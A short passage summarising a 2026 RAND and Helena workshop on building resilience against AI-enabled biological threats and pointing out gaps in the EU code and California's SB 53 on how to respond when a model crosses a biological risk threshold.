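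*Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day workshop that RAND and Helena held in Washington in January 2026 for 22 AI researchers, industry leaders, biosecurity experts, ethicists and others. Small teams each worked on one part of the chain of risk, such as AI capabilities, supply chains or gaps in governance, and developed ways to reduce the risk. They worked out who would have to do what, which other measures each plan depended on and how the plan might fail. Participants in the earlier, larger Paris workshop that RAND ran with NTI had considered when governments should act.

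The laws are weakest on how to respond when a model crosses a biological threshold. The EU code requires only a high-level description of the safeguards that each tier would trigger, and SB 53 leaves the response to the company's own framework. Both mainly bind AI developers, but some of the most useful responses may have to come from DNA suppliers, hospitals or police. These groups have no duties under either text and may never see the full report.
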